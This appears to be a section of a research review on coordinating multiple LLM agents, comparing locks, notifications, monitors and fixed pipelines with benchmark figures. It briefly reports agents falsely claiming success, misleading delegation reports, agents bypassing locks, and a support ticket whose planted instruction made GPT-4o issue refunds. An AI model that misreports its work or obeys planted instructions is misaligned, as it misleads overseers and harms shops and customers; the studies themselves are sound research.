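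In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put all agents in one workspace. Their system, STORM, rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. It returns the current text, the differences and a list of outdated files, so the model can revise its edit while its reasoning is still in context. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's edits.

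With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of the tests per repository on a coding benchmark, compared with 63.8% for worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM also beat worktrees, but a single agent averaged slightly higher than STORM. The earlier *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that worktrees did better than a shared workspace. The two results are compatible because that shared workspace relied on instructions to keep agents apart.

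STORM's rule also rejects harmless edits. Even if B only corrects a comment in `utils.py`, A has to try again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) contrasts such freshness checks with a predicate, a test of whether the condition an action relies on still holds. For A, the predicate would be "`utils.py` defines `f_A`", and B's corrected comment would pass. But someone has to state the condition, which is easy for "no payment is open" and hard when it must cover every assumption behind a software design.

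A check on writes can also miss stale information that an agent passes on in words. In a test from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket twice, while a second read the first version and handed the case on. Snapshot isolation, a common database setting, checks only transactions that write. The second agent had written nothing, so the outdated handoff went through.

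### Notify the agent and let it repair

CoAgent is the strongest case for giving models part of the coordination work. Lyu and colleagues point out that a database transaction cannot judge whether a conflict matters, so the system can only delay or discard the transaction. A model can read the conflicting change and redo only the affected steps. In the ten-minute example, B might need one more minute to update the new call in `main.py`. Both agents would then finish in 11 minutes and use 21 minutes of inference in total.

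Telling every agent about every change can leave agents revising their work forever, a problem called livelock. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Both write 4, learn that the other value has changed, write 2, and so on without end. CoAgent prevents this by fixing an order when the agents start and notifying each agent only of changes made by agents earlier in that order. The first agent sets *x* to 4 and keeps it, while the second corrects *y* to 2 and stops.

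Code and models then divide the work as follows:

1. Each tool declares what it reads and writes, and code tracks every call.
2. Code hides the writes of later agents from earlier ones.
3. Writes take effect at once, because a live system has no private copy. Each reversible write comes with a prepared action that undoes it.
4. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, code undoes the later writes and restores the right order.
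5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, code sends the later agent the new value. Its model decides whether its plan still holds and repairs what depended on the old value.
6. Code holds back irreversible actions, such as payments, until every earlier agent has committed.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks, five from office software and five from repairing faults in a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs programs across many machines. They took the first task of each pair from existing benchmarks and wrote the second to conflict with it. They ran each method ten times per pair on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

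In one pair, agent A had to replace a faulty version of three services. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one of those services that would later receive a little live traffic. Without control, A listed the services, and then B copied the faulty version just before A repaired the original. The canary wasn't on A's list, so it remained faulty, though both agents reported success.

| Method | Time in the canary case | Result there | Average speed over ten pairs, relative to serial |
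|---|---|---|---|
| Serial execution | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No control | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Over all ten pairs, CoAgent stayed within 5% of the correctness of serial runs and used 1.15 times as many tokens, compared with 1.83 times for optimistic control. Uncontrolled runs were correct only 13% of the time. The pairs were built to conflict, which is the worst case for locks and retries. If agents rarely used the same state, optimistic control would seldom retry and CoAgent would offer less benefit. The test also ran only two agents at a time.

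### What advisory control gives up

In the missing 5%, or five of 100 trials, the agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could plausibly lie between about 2% and 11%. Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's result is serializable, but the proof assumes that a notified agent always judges and repairs correctly. A failed optimistic check stops an outdated write regardless of the model's judgment.

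The wording of a notice also matters. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions about documents in a workspace, changed a fact in a file before the agent read it, and restored the fact just afterwards. With a one-line notice that the file had changed, the agents answered 23 to 31 questions correctly, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 24 without it. The paper's system, Concord, either replaced the outdated text in the agent's context or removed it and made the agent reread the file, and all three models then answered all 40 questions correctly. CoAgent's notices include the new value, which may explain its lower error rate, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Concord corrects only what the agent reads next, so any file the agent had already written from the old fact would still need repair.

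Suppose Reviewer comes before Payer in CoAgent's order at the refund desk and lowers an approval from 40 to 30 euros. Code would hold the payment until Reviewer had committed and tell Payer about the change. But Payer might decide that the notice didn't matter and try to pay 40 anyway. The refund layer's guard would reject that payment because it compares the amount with the record. Advisory control therefore better suits work that someone can repair later, with a guard in front of anything irreversible.

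The proof also covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. If an agent briefly publishes a wrong price, CoAgent can restore the right one, but it can't cancel orders customers placed in the meantime. CoAgent detects a conflict only if the tools declare everything they read and write. Where no such tools exist, a separate model builds them, and CoAgent would miss conflicts involving any read or write that model failed to declare.

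### Reaching for the same thing at the same moment

A team can also get stuck before anyone has changed anything, when every agent claims part of what it needs. The dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formalised in 1965, illustrates this. Agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can get a second.

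*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the dining philosophers problem to groups of five identical models. On each step, an agent could pick up either fork, put its forks down or wait. Each condition was run 20 or 30 times, with agents acting either all at once or in turn.

| Model | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
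| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

The benchmark uses "deadlock" broadly. It counts a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent holds two, although an agent could still put its fork down. It also counts runs that reach the 30-step limit. Most of Claude's failures when acting in turn reached this limit, since it spent about 36% of its actions waiting. Taking turns also slowed the work, with GPT-5.2's groups eating 0.115 meals per step, compared with 0.446 when they acted at once.

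Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most, with all agents acting at once:

- **Communication.** One round of messages before each action left deadlock at 87%. Three rounds brought it to 0% and five to 5%. With one round, agents can announce clashing plans but have no chance to revise them. Three rounds took four to five times as many model calls.
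- **Prompts.** Deadlock was 100% when the prompt omitted the goal, and 5% when it asked agents to think about what the others would do. It was 0% when the prompt told agents to vary their timing, and also when it told even-numbered agents to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left.
- **Group size.** Deadlock fell from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten. Random choices improved as well, from 13% to 0%. The larger group probably gained because a jam now requires all ten agents to hold one fork each, not because the models coordinated better.

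Each result of zero failures comes from only 20 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. The models are also all older than today's best. The even-and-odd rule is the clearest example of what a builder can do, because it prevents the agents from all holding their left forks at once. A prompt can state the rule, but code that grants both forks together or neither would prevent the jam for any model.

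### What builders of large teams found

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried letting agents manage their own locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file and locked it while they updated it. They held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting did not help.

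Some of these failures came from asking models to handle the locks. Code that acquired and released the locks could have prevented agents from forgetting to release them, but agents would still have had to wait while the lock holder ran inference. Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor succeeded by dividing the work between planners, which create tasks, and workers, which each complete one task in their own copy of the repository without talking to other workers.

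*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a simpler scheme used at Anthropic. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate copies of one repository, and each claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder named `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim, so the agents did not have to settle it themselves. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the model usually resolved them.

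The claims worked while there were many separate tests to fix. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, and 16 agents did no better than one. Carlini solved this by changing the task so that each agent could work on a different bug. A test harness compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler.

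Both are engineers' accounts, not controlled experiments. Cursor also switched models along the way, so the improvement can't be attributed to the role division alone. Both accounts still report that dividing the work well helped more than locking it.

Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also held up work, since one small mistake stopped everyone and many agents rushed to fix it at once. Lin's team now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final repair pass before release. This is possible in a code repository because a later commit can repair an earlier one.

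## Which design finishes more work, and at what cost?

A control that blocks a bad step can also delay useful work, as Cursor's team found when hundreds of workers had to wait for one integrator. Several experiments have compared how much work different designs finish, but most vary something other than who enforces the protocol.

### Four designs on the same tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Xia and colleagues, who tested all four designs on the range between conversation and code on their 48 tasks. The tasks ran in simulators and included merging code, writing a survey paper and running a semiconductor plant. A program checked each run against a list of objectives. Each design attempted every task nine times on each of two models, with no, one or two injected faults, for a total of 3,456 runs. Every design except free conversation used protocols that had passed the model checker's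 search.

These are the results for gpt-5-mini, the stronger of the two models:

| Design | Runs that met every objective | Objectives met on average | Deadlock or livelock | Tool steps per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% | 62 | 93 |
| Protocol in prompts | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% | 70 | 136 |
| Mediated | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 53 | 125 |
| Free conversation | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% | 203 | 229 |

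When agents coordinated through free conversation, 61.2% of tool calls ran into a resource that another agent was already using. Writing the protocol into the prompts and giving agents tools for locks and messages raised the share of complete runs by 40 percentage points. Having code reject undeclared operations added another 12 points and cut deadlock and livelock by more than half.

The monitored design also needed the fewest tool steps per complete run, about 76, compared with 100 for the protocol in prompts, 119 for the mediated design and 693 for free conversation. These figures assume that an unfinished run is worthless and that the builder starts again until one succeeds. They also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, so they underestimate the steps needed by any design that fails on the same tasks each time.

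Xia and colleagues built the tasks to test coordination over shared resources, so the differences would probably be smaller in jobs where agents rarely need the same resource.

### Why the safest design left work unfinished

The mediated design got stuck least often, but it completed fewer runs than prompts alone. Xia and colleagues trace the shortfall to domain tools that fail unexpectedly. For example, if the shop's photo service goes down while Reviewer is checking a claim, a monitored Reviewer can use a permitted channel to ask Intake for a written description. A mediated Reviewer can only return an error to code, and if the code has no step for a missing photograph, the request stays open.

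The published rates fit this explanation. In the mediated design, 55.3% of runs missed at least one objective but only 4.5% ended in deadlock or livelock, so at least half of all runs fell short without getting stuck. The same subtraction gives about 10% for the monitored design. The averages imply that unfinished mediated runs had met, on average, only about 61% of their objectives, although Xia and colleagues write that mediated runs stall on the last few. The designs ranked in the same order with and without injected faults, so the mediator's weakness did not depend on those faults.

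The experiment is therefore evidence only against a mediator with no way to recover, not against mediation in general. The refund layer would escalate such a request instead of leaving it open, but the system would be of little use to a supervisor who received half of all requests. A developer could add a branch for each failure that appears in testing, or let a model propose the next step and have code check it.

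### The same designs on a weaker model

When Xia and colleagues switched to the smaller gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediated designs and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The mediated design therefore overtook the protocol in prompts, meeting roughly 63% of objectives against at most 56%.

The monitor also rejected more invalid operations on the smaller model, with more than five per run on gpt-5-nano and about three on gpt-5-mini. Agents with the protocol only in their prompts broke lock rules 42 times on gpt-5-nano and 8 times on gpt-5-mini. The monitored and mediated designs had no lock violations on either model.

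Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with absorbing much of the loss, but enforcement is the more likely cause. The agents with the protocol in their prompts also had instructions derived from it, and they still lost at least 30 points. The monitored agents differed from them in having the protocol enforced.

### One agent under two kinds of control

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares the two kinds of control in a single agent. The agent translated COBOL programs, about 1,200 lines long on average, into Python. COBOL is an old programming language that still runs many financial and government systems. In one version, code fixed the order of tools, the checks and the retries. In the other, the model chose the next tool, how to repair a failure and when to stop. Both versions used the same models, prompts,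 tools and programs.

A run succeeded if the Python program ran without errors and passed every test. Accuracy was the share of tests on which the output matched the original program's. To measure the worst case, Lwin and Kumar translated each program repeatedly and took the 5th percentile of that program's accuracy scores.

| Model | Who controls the steps | Successful runs | Average accuracy | 5th percentile of accuracy |
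|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 90.2% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 91.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 91.0% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 93.7% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 87.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 90.6% | 95.8% | 94.1% |

Model control gave a better chance of a fully working translation, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Code control gave slightly higher accuracy and a better worst case, by a point at most. These results are compatible because a model that can improvise rescues some translations but leaves the others further from correct. The averages imply that an unsuccessful run passed 65% to 70% of its tests under code control, but only 43% to 56% under model control.

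Lwin and Kumar also conclude that code control reduces variation between runs. Their figures support this clearly only for Grok, where the 5th percentile was 1.0 point below the average under code control and 1.7 points below it under model control. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gap was 0.7 points under code control and 0.6 under model control. The paper does not give the number of repeated runs or test the differences for significance. The passes it lists for each module under code control add up to 9,084, but the stated total is 9,006. Lwin is affiliated with Astrio, the company whose public repository holds the code, so an independent replication would be useful.

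The difference in token use was much larger. On the more complex groups of programs, the model-controlled version often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 for the code-controlled version. Lwin and Kumar report that code control reduced token use by up to a factor of 3.5.

A builder could run the fixed pipeline on every program first and pass the translations that fail their tests, roughly one in ten, to a model in control. If model control costs 3.5 times as much per program, this combination would cost about 1.35 times as much as the pipeline alone. Rerunning the pipeline would probably help less, because the 5th percentile for a typical program was so close to its average that the same programs seem to have failed each time. Lwin and Kumar did not test either approach.

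### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising larger teams. In one design, a coordinator model read the task and assigned a role to every other agent, and those agents then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked one at a time in a fixed order, and each read what the earlier ones had finished before choosing its own role or sitting out.

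With 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 for quality and the coordinator 0.767. The fixed order also scored higher on DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713). The tasks were synthetic jobs with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. Another model, GPT-5.4, gave each answer one to four points for each of four qualities, so the Claude scores correspond to about 14.0 and 12.3 points out of 16.

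In the winning design, a fixed rule sets the order and models choose the roles, although the paper's title recommends dropping hierarchy. In a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, this fixed-order design scored 0.724, the coordinator scored 0.640, and a fully autonomous design in which all agents chose their roles at the same moment scored 0.503. The coordinator was itself a model, so the experiment provides no evidence against coordination by code.

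In a separate test with eight agents, the weaker model did worse with more freedom. GLM-5 scored 0.519 when agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 and 0.574. Dochkina infers that only models above some capability threshold benefit from autonomy. Two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and GLM-5 still did better when its agents chose their own roles within a fixed order than when a coordinator assigned them.

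The judge's scores may also be unreliable. In another part of the study, where agents had assigned roles, the judge, GPT-5.4, gave GPT-4.1-mini 0.971 and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that rigid structures hold strong models back, but the judge may instead have preferred a certain style of answer. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges can favour wordy responses, and plans a comparison with human ratings.

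### When one design reads more than another

In Dochkina's fixed order, later agents could read the finished work of earlier ones, while the coordinator's workers ran in parallel and could not see each other's results. The fixed order may therefore have done better because its agents had more information, regardless of how well it divided the work.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate these two causes. Let *H* be everything the agent that makes the final decision has read. The probability that its decision is wrong is

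*V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*),

where *V*(*H*) is the lowest error rate that anyone could reach from *H*, and *e*(*H*) is the additional error from using *H* badly.

Suppose Reviewer reads only Intake's summary, "jacket torn at the sleeve", and 20% of such tears are the customer's own fault. If the summary never mentions the cause, the best policy is to approve every claim, which is wrong 20% of the time, so *V* is 0.20. If Reviewer is wrong 25% of the time, *e* is the remaining 0.05. A second agent that rereads the same summary can remove at most those 5 percentage points, but an agent that opens the photograph can lower *V*.

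Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise the argument that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, no one can tell whether a gain came from better coordination. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares what rival studies hold fixed, and cites research in which a single agent working over several turns matched a multi-agent workflow using the same model.

The confound matters less to a builder comparing two complete systems on a particular job than to one who wants to apply the result elsewhere. A team that did better because it read more may lose its advantage against a single agent with the same documents.

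### Five structures with the same information

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 in five team structures, with the same tools, prompt template and limit on reply length in each. The task was to estimate the probability of events listed on Polymarket, a site where people bet on outcomes. All 100 markets settled after the model's training data ended, and web search was off.

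The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The market's price scored 0.152.

| Structure | Brier score | Tokens per market | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, combined by code | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
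| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the forecasts nearly match | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The differences in score could be due to chance. Comparing five structures in pairs takes ten tests, and each could produce a fluke, so the usual correction lowers the *p*-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The smallest *p*-value was 0.075, which is above even the uncorrected threshold. A second method, which repeatedly resamples the markets, suggested that discussion until agreement was worse than three of the other structures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat this result as exploratory.

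They also estimated how many markets a follow-up would need to confirm the observed differences if they were real. Confirming that discussion until agreement does worse would take about 390 to 480 markets, and distinguishing most other pairs of designs would take 1,100 to 2,500. The separate forecasts and the planner with specialists were so close that telling them apart would take more than a million.

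The designs differ more clearly in token use than in score. The three-stage sequence used 3.6 times as many tokens as the separate forecasts and improved the score by 0.006, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in this experiment. The planner and the debate used more tokens than the separate forecasts and scored worse.

Discussion can make forecasts worse, as it did in a market on whether Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination. The market's estimate was about 87%, and four of the structures gave 83% to 87%. The agents that had to converge settled on 35%, but she was nominated.

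The study still leaves mostly open whether code or models should coordinate agents, because code set the order of turns in all five structures and only the planner let a model divide up the work. Web search was also off, so the agents had little information that the market price did not already include, which limited how much any structure could gain.

### What a seventeenfold amplification of errors means

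*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same total budget of reasoning steps. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The study is often known by the number 180, which counts only the first four benchmarks, run with nine models and five structures. Two later benchmarks, with eight models each, added the other 80.

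The study's error amplification figures estimate, from the tokens in the execution records, how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. They do not count failed tasks. Errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 when code joined the outputs of independent agents without comparing them, and by a factor of 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the agents' work.

The ratio of failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails 40% of its tasks, a team with that ratio fails 44% to 52%. If the single agent fails more than 6% of its tasks, a ratio of 17.2 is impossible, because the team would have to fail more than 100% of its tasks. The orchestrator was also a model, so the contrast supports having a step that checks the work, but it does not show that code should do the checking.

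Results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, all four team structures beat the single agent by 57% to 81% in relative terms, because agents could search news and company filings in parallel. On planning tasks in Minecraft, all four did worse by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the items and craft the object in three steps. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. On software bug fixes, all four did slightly worse than the single agent, although that benchmark used only 20 problems per configuration.

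Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict performance from features such as the number of tools. The model explains about 37% of the variation in performance between configurations, and it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. It is therefore more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting a score.

### Tokens, time and design work

Tokens are the easiest cost to measure. Kim and colleagues found that coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, was 58% for teams of independent agents, 285% for teams with an orchestrator, and 515% for teams that combined an orchestrator with discussion among peers.

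The cost ratio between the two COBOL versions is a safer guide than the dollar amounts. Lwin and Kumar estimate that the most expensive group of programs cost more than $140 per successful translation under model control and about $40 under code control. At roughly 2 million tokens per translation, the model-control figure works out to around $70 per million tokens. By comparison, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov paid $109.65 for about 17.1 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.6, or about $6.40 per million.

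The fastest design can differ from the one that uses the fewest tokens. With 16 agents, Dochkina's fixed order needs 16 rounds of calls in a row, while the coordinator needs one call and then a parallel round. At 20 seconds per call, the fixed order takes more than five minutes and the coordinator takes 40 seconds. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, mediated agents took the fewest steps but needed a third more time than monitored ones, perhaps because they waited for the mediator.

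Coordination by code also takes design work, since someone has to list the states, the permitted moves and the responses to failure. Models can now draft much of this, as in TraceFix's verification loop. Better notation may also reduce the work. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a report from an online shop where a dedicated language for agent workflows cut development time by 67% compared with ordinary code, though that is only one deployment.

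Whether building a fixed pipeline pays off depends on how often the job runs. Suppose the pipeline saves 1.5 million tokens per run, as in the harder COBOL translations, and tokens cost $6.40 per million. It then saves about $10 per run, so if it takes an engineer a week to build, at a cost of $4,000, it pays for itself after roughly 400 runs. For a job that runs ten times, letting a model decide the steps is cheaper, unless a mistake would be expensive.

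A fixed pipeline also needs reliable checks between its stages. Lwin and Kumar acknowledge that its advantage may shrink where the checks are weak or absent. The COBOL suite had tests with known answers for every program, but few jobs come with such tests.

### The objection from stronger models

All five experiments used older models than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which were among the best available in late 2026. TraceFix used gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, which were small even for their generation. Kim and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lwin and Kumar used models of a similar age. Dochkina's main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used Claude Opus 4.6. A sceptic can fairly argue that enforcement compensates for weak models and will soon be unnecessary.

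Some of the evidence supports this. With gpt-5-nano, the monitored design met roughly 18 to 24 points more of the objectives than the protocol in prompts. With gpt-5-mini, the gap was only 3 points. If the gap kept shrinking, a stronger model might finish as much work with prompts alone. Mediation also removes flexibility, which is more valuable when agents can use it well. That may be why the mediated design did better than prompts with the weaker model but worse with the stronger one. But two models from one company don't establish a trend, and even with gpt-5-mini, prompts alone led to more than twice as many deadlocks and livelocks as the monitored design.

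Stronger models may also reduce the need for teams. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. A single strong agent still needs a guard, though, because one with a payment tool can pay for the same order twice.

More recent work suggests that better models have not yet made delegation dependable. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions by handing searches to other agents. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the answer depended on events after the delegating model's training, delegation could make accuracy much worse than when the same model used the search tools directly. The delegating model distorted the question, or the agents lost information as they passed it on.

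Models also have trouble choosing which model to delegate to. In *DecisionBench* (2026), models working on long tasks could pass parts of the work to other models. They picked the best-suited one only 14.2% of the time, or 29.5% when they could look up information about the other models. The better choices lowered the average cost but left the quality of the results about the same.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined a failure closer to the false reports at the refund desk. In 1,200 runs, six models reviewed sets of files, and in half of the runs they had to use subagents. Delegation increased the share of the material that each model read. But when a review was incomplete, the final report was still misleading about what the agents had covered.

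*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also cites a study in which orchestration depth limited how far a system could grow, regardless of the model. If that holds more widely, some coordination overhead will remain even as agents improve.

The objection is strongest where enforcement exists to raise the completion rate. There, the benefit will probably shrink as models improve, and it is worth testing again with each new model. A guard on payments exists to stop wrong payments. Suppose a shop handles 1,000 requests a day and a better model cuts wrong payment proposals from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Without the guard, the shop would still make about one wrong payment a day, down from ten. The guard would stop any wrong payment that lacks a matching approval, and it would block a correct payment only when the record or the rule is wrong.

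## How much do failure-free test runs prove?

Suppose the shop lets a new model pay refunds without a guard and finds no wrong payments in 1,000 test requests. This result only estimates, from a sample, how often the model goes wrong. With the refund layer, rules 1 and 2 hold for every proposal a model could write, provided the guard's code is correct and every payment goes through it. The layer still needs testing to look for mistakes in the code or ways around it.

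### What zero failures can rule out

A sample with no failures doesn't imply a failure rate of zero. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result. It contains every rate *p* that lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *p̂*, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself:

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, *p̂* is 0 and the left side is *p*². Dividing both sides by *p* gives *p* ≤ *z*²(1 − *p*) / *n*, and solving for *p* gives

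*p* ≤ *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z*² is about 3.84.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 16.1%, a tester would still see 20 clean runs out of 20 about 3% of the time. When failure rates are small, lowering the upper limit on the rate tenfold takes about ten times as many clean runs. A shop with 1,000 requests a day could see 3,840 clean test runs and still make one wrong payment a day.

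The formula can also be used to check published results. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report an upper limit of 16.1% for the changes that ended deadlock among their dining philosophers, which matches the 20 runs they list for each of those conditions. They report a limit of 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick acting in turn, which matches the 30 runs they list.

### When the limit no longer applies

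The formula assumes that the test runs are independent and that they use the same system and mix of tasks as real use. Changing the prompt breaks this assumption. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks when the prompt told agents which fork to pick up first, but it deadlocked in 90% of runs with the default prompt. Changing the model's hosting provider can also change the rate.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured how often models request a sensitive action in the same turn as other calls. This matters because in five of the six agent frameworks Khan tested, pausing one call for human approval did not stop the others in the same step. The sixth had no approval step before an action. Llama 3.3 70B almost never made such requests through one routing service, but through another provider it did so in 64 of 769 usable runs, including 90% of the runs on one task.

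The mix of tasks matters as much. On a customer-service benchmark, Khan found 71 turns in which a model requested a sensitive action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. The formula would put the rate of that combination at no more than 5%. On tasks that Khan wrote to allow it, GPT-4o produced the combination in 14% of runs overall and in 75% of runs on one task. GPT-4o also requested two sensitive actions together in 9 of the 52 benchmark turns in which it requested at least one, but in all 500 runs of tasks chosen because they needed two.

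An attacker can choose the task. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs. An attacker may also trigger rare failures by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can then reuse the wording that worked.

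Repeated runs of the same case are also worth less than their number suggests. A common correction replaces *n* with an effective sample size,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how alike the results for one case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a tester runs 20 refund requests ten times each and sees no failure in 200 runs. With ρ = 0.5, these count as about 36 runs, and the upper limit rises from 1.9% to 9.6%. The clean sample can't reveal ρ, because every result is the same, so the tester has to take it from a comparable test in which some runs failed.

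*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) applied this correction in a study of agents that got no clear response to charges, emails and other writes. The tasks came from only 12 templates. For failures that an agent could resolve by checking the record, GPT-6 Astra's rate of duplicate actions was 0%, with an upper limit of 9%. About 40 independent runs without a duplicate would give the same limit.

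### Comparing designs that differ by chance

Chance also affects comparisons between two designs. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested two ways of passing on warnings about failed attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 online-shop tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench twice, and also played the customer. When the first attempt at a task failed, code stored its last three tool calls as warnings. In the "pull" version, the prompt for the second attempt included a summary of these warnings. In the "intercept" version, the framework added a warning to a tool's reply if the agent repeated a stored call exactly. The baseline did not use the stored warnings.

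Second attempts succeeded 54% of the time in all three versions. The warnings could affect only tasks that had failed on the first attempt, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also compared each pair of versions on the tasks that both versions had failed at first.

| Comparison | Tasks | Success on second attempt | Tasks with different results | Wins for each | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull and baseline | 28 | 14% and 29% | 8 | 2 and 6 | 0.29 |
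| Intercept and baseline | 35 | 20% and 34% | 17 | 6 and 11 | 0.33 |
| Pull and intercept | 29 | 28% and 28% | 10 | 5 and 5 | 1.00 |

Only tasks on which the two versions had different outcomes can provide evidence that one is better, and there were 8, 17 and 10 such tasks. With eight, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if all eight favour the same version. With 17, the split must be at least 13 to 4. The experiment was therefore too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm.

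The warnings may also have been poor. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also served as the judge, put the real mistake before the stored calls in 77% of 30 failures. A warning about cancelling one shipped order did not appear when the agent tried to cancel another. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy treat both explanations as hypotheses.

Their more useful result comes from the first attempts, when the store was still empty. The baseline and intercept versions were set up to send the model equivalent requests at that point, yet the baseline scored 10 points higher. The gap was zero in a repeat of the whole experiment. Pull beat intercept by 18 points on first attempts (*p* = 0.012 after correction for multiple comparisons), then trailed it by 3 points in the repeat. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, which is one likely source of this noise.

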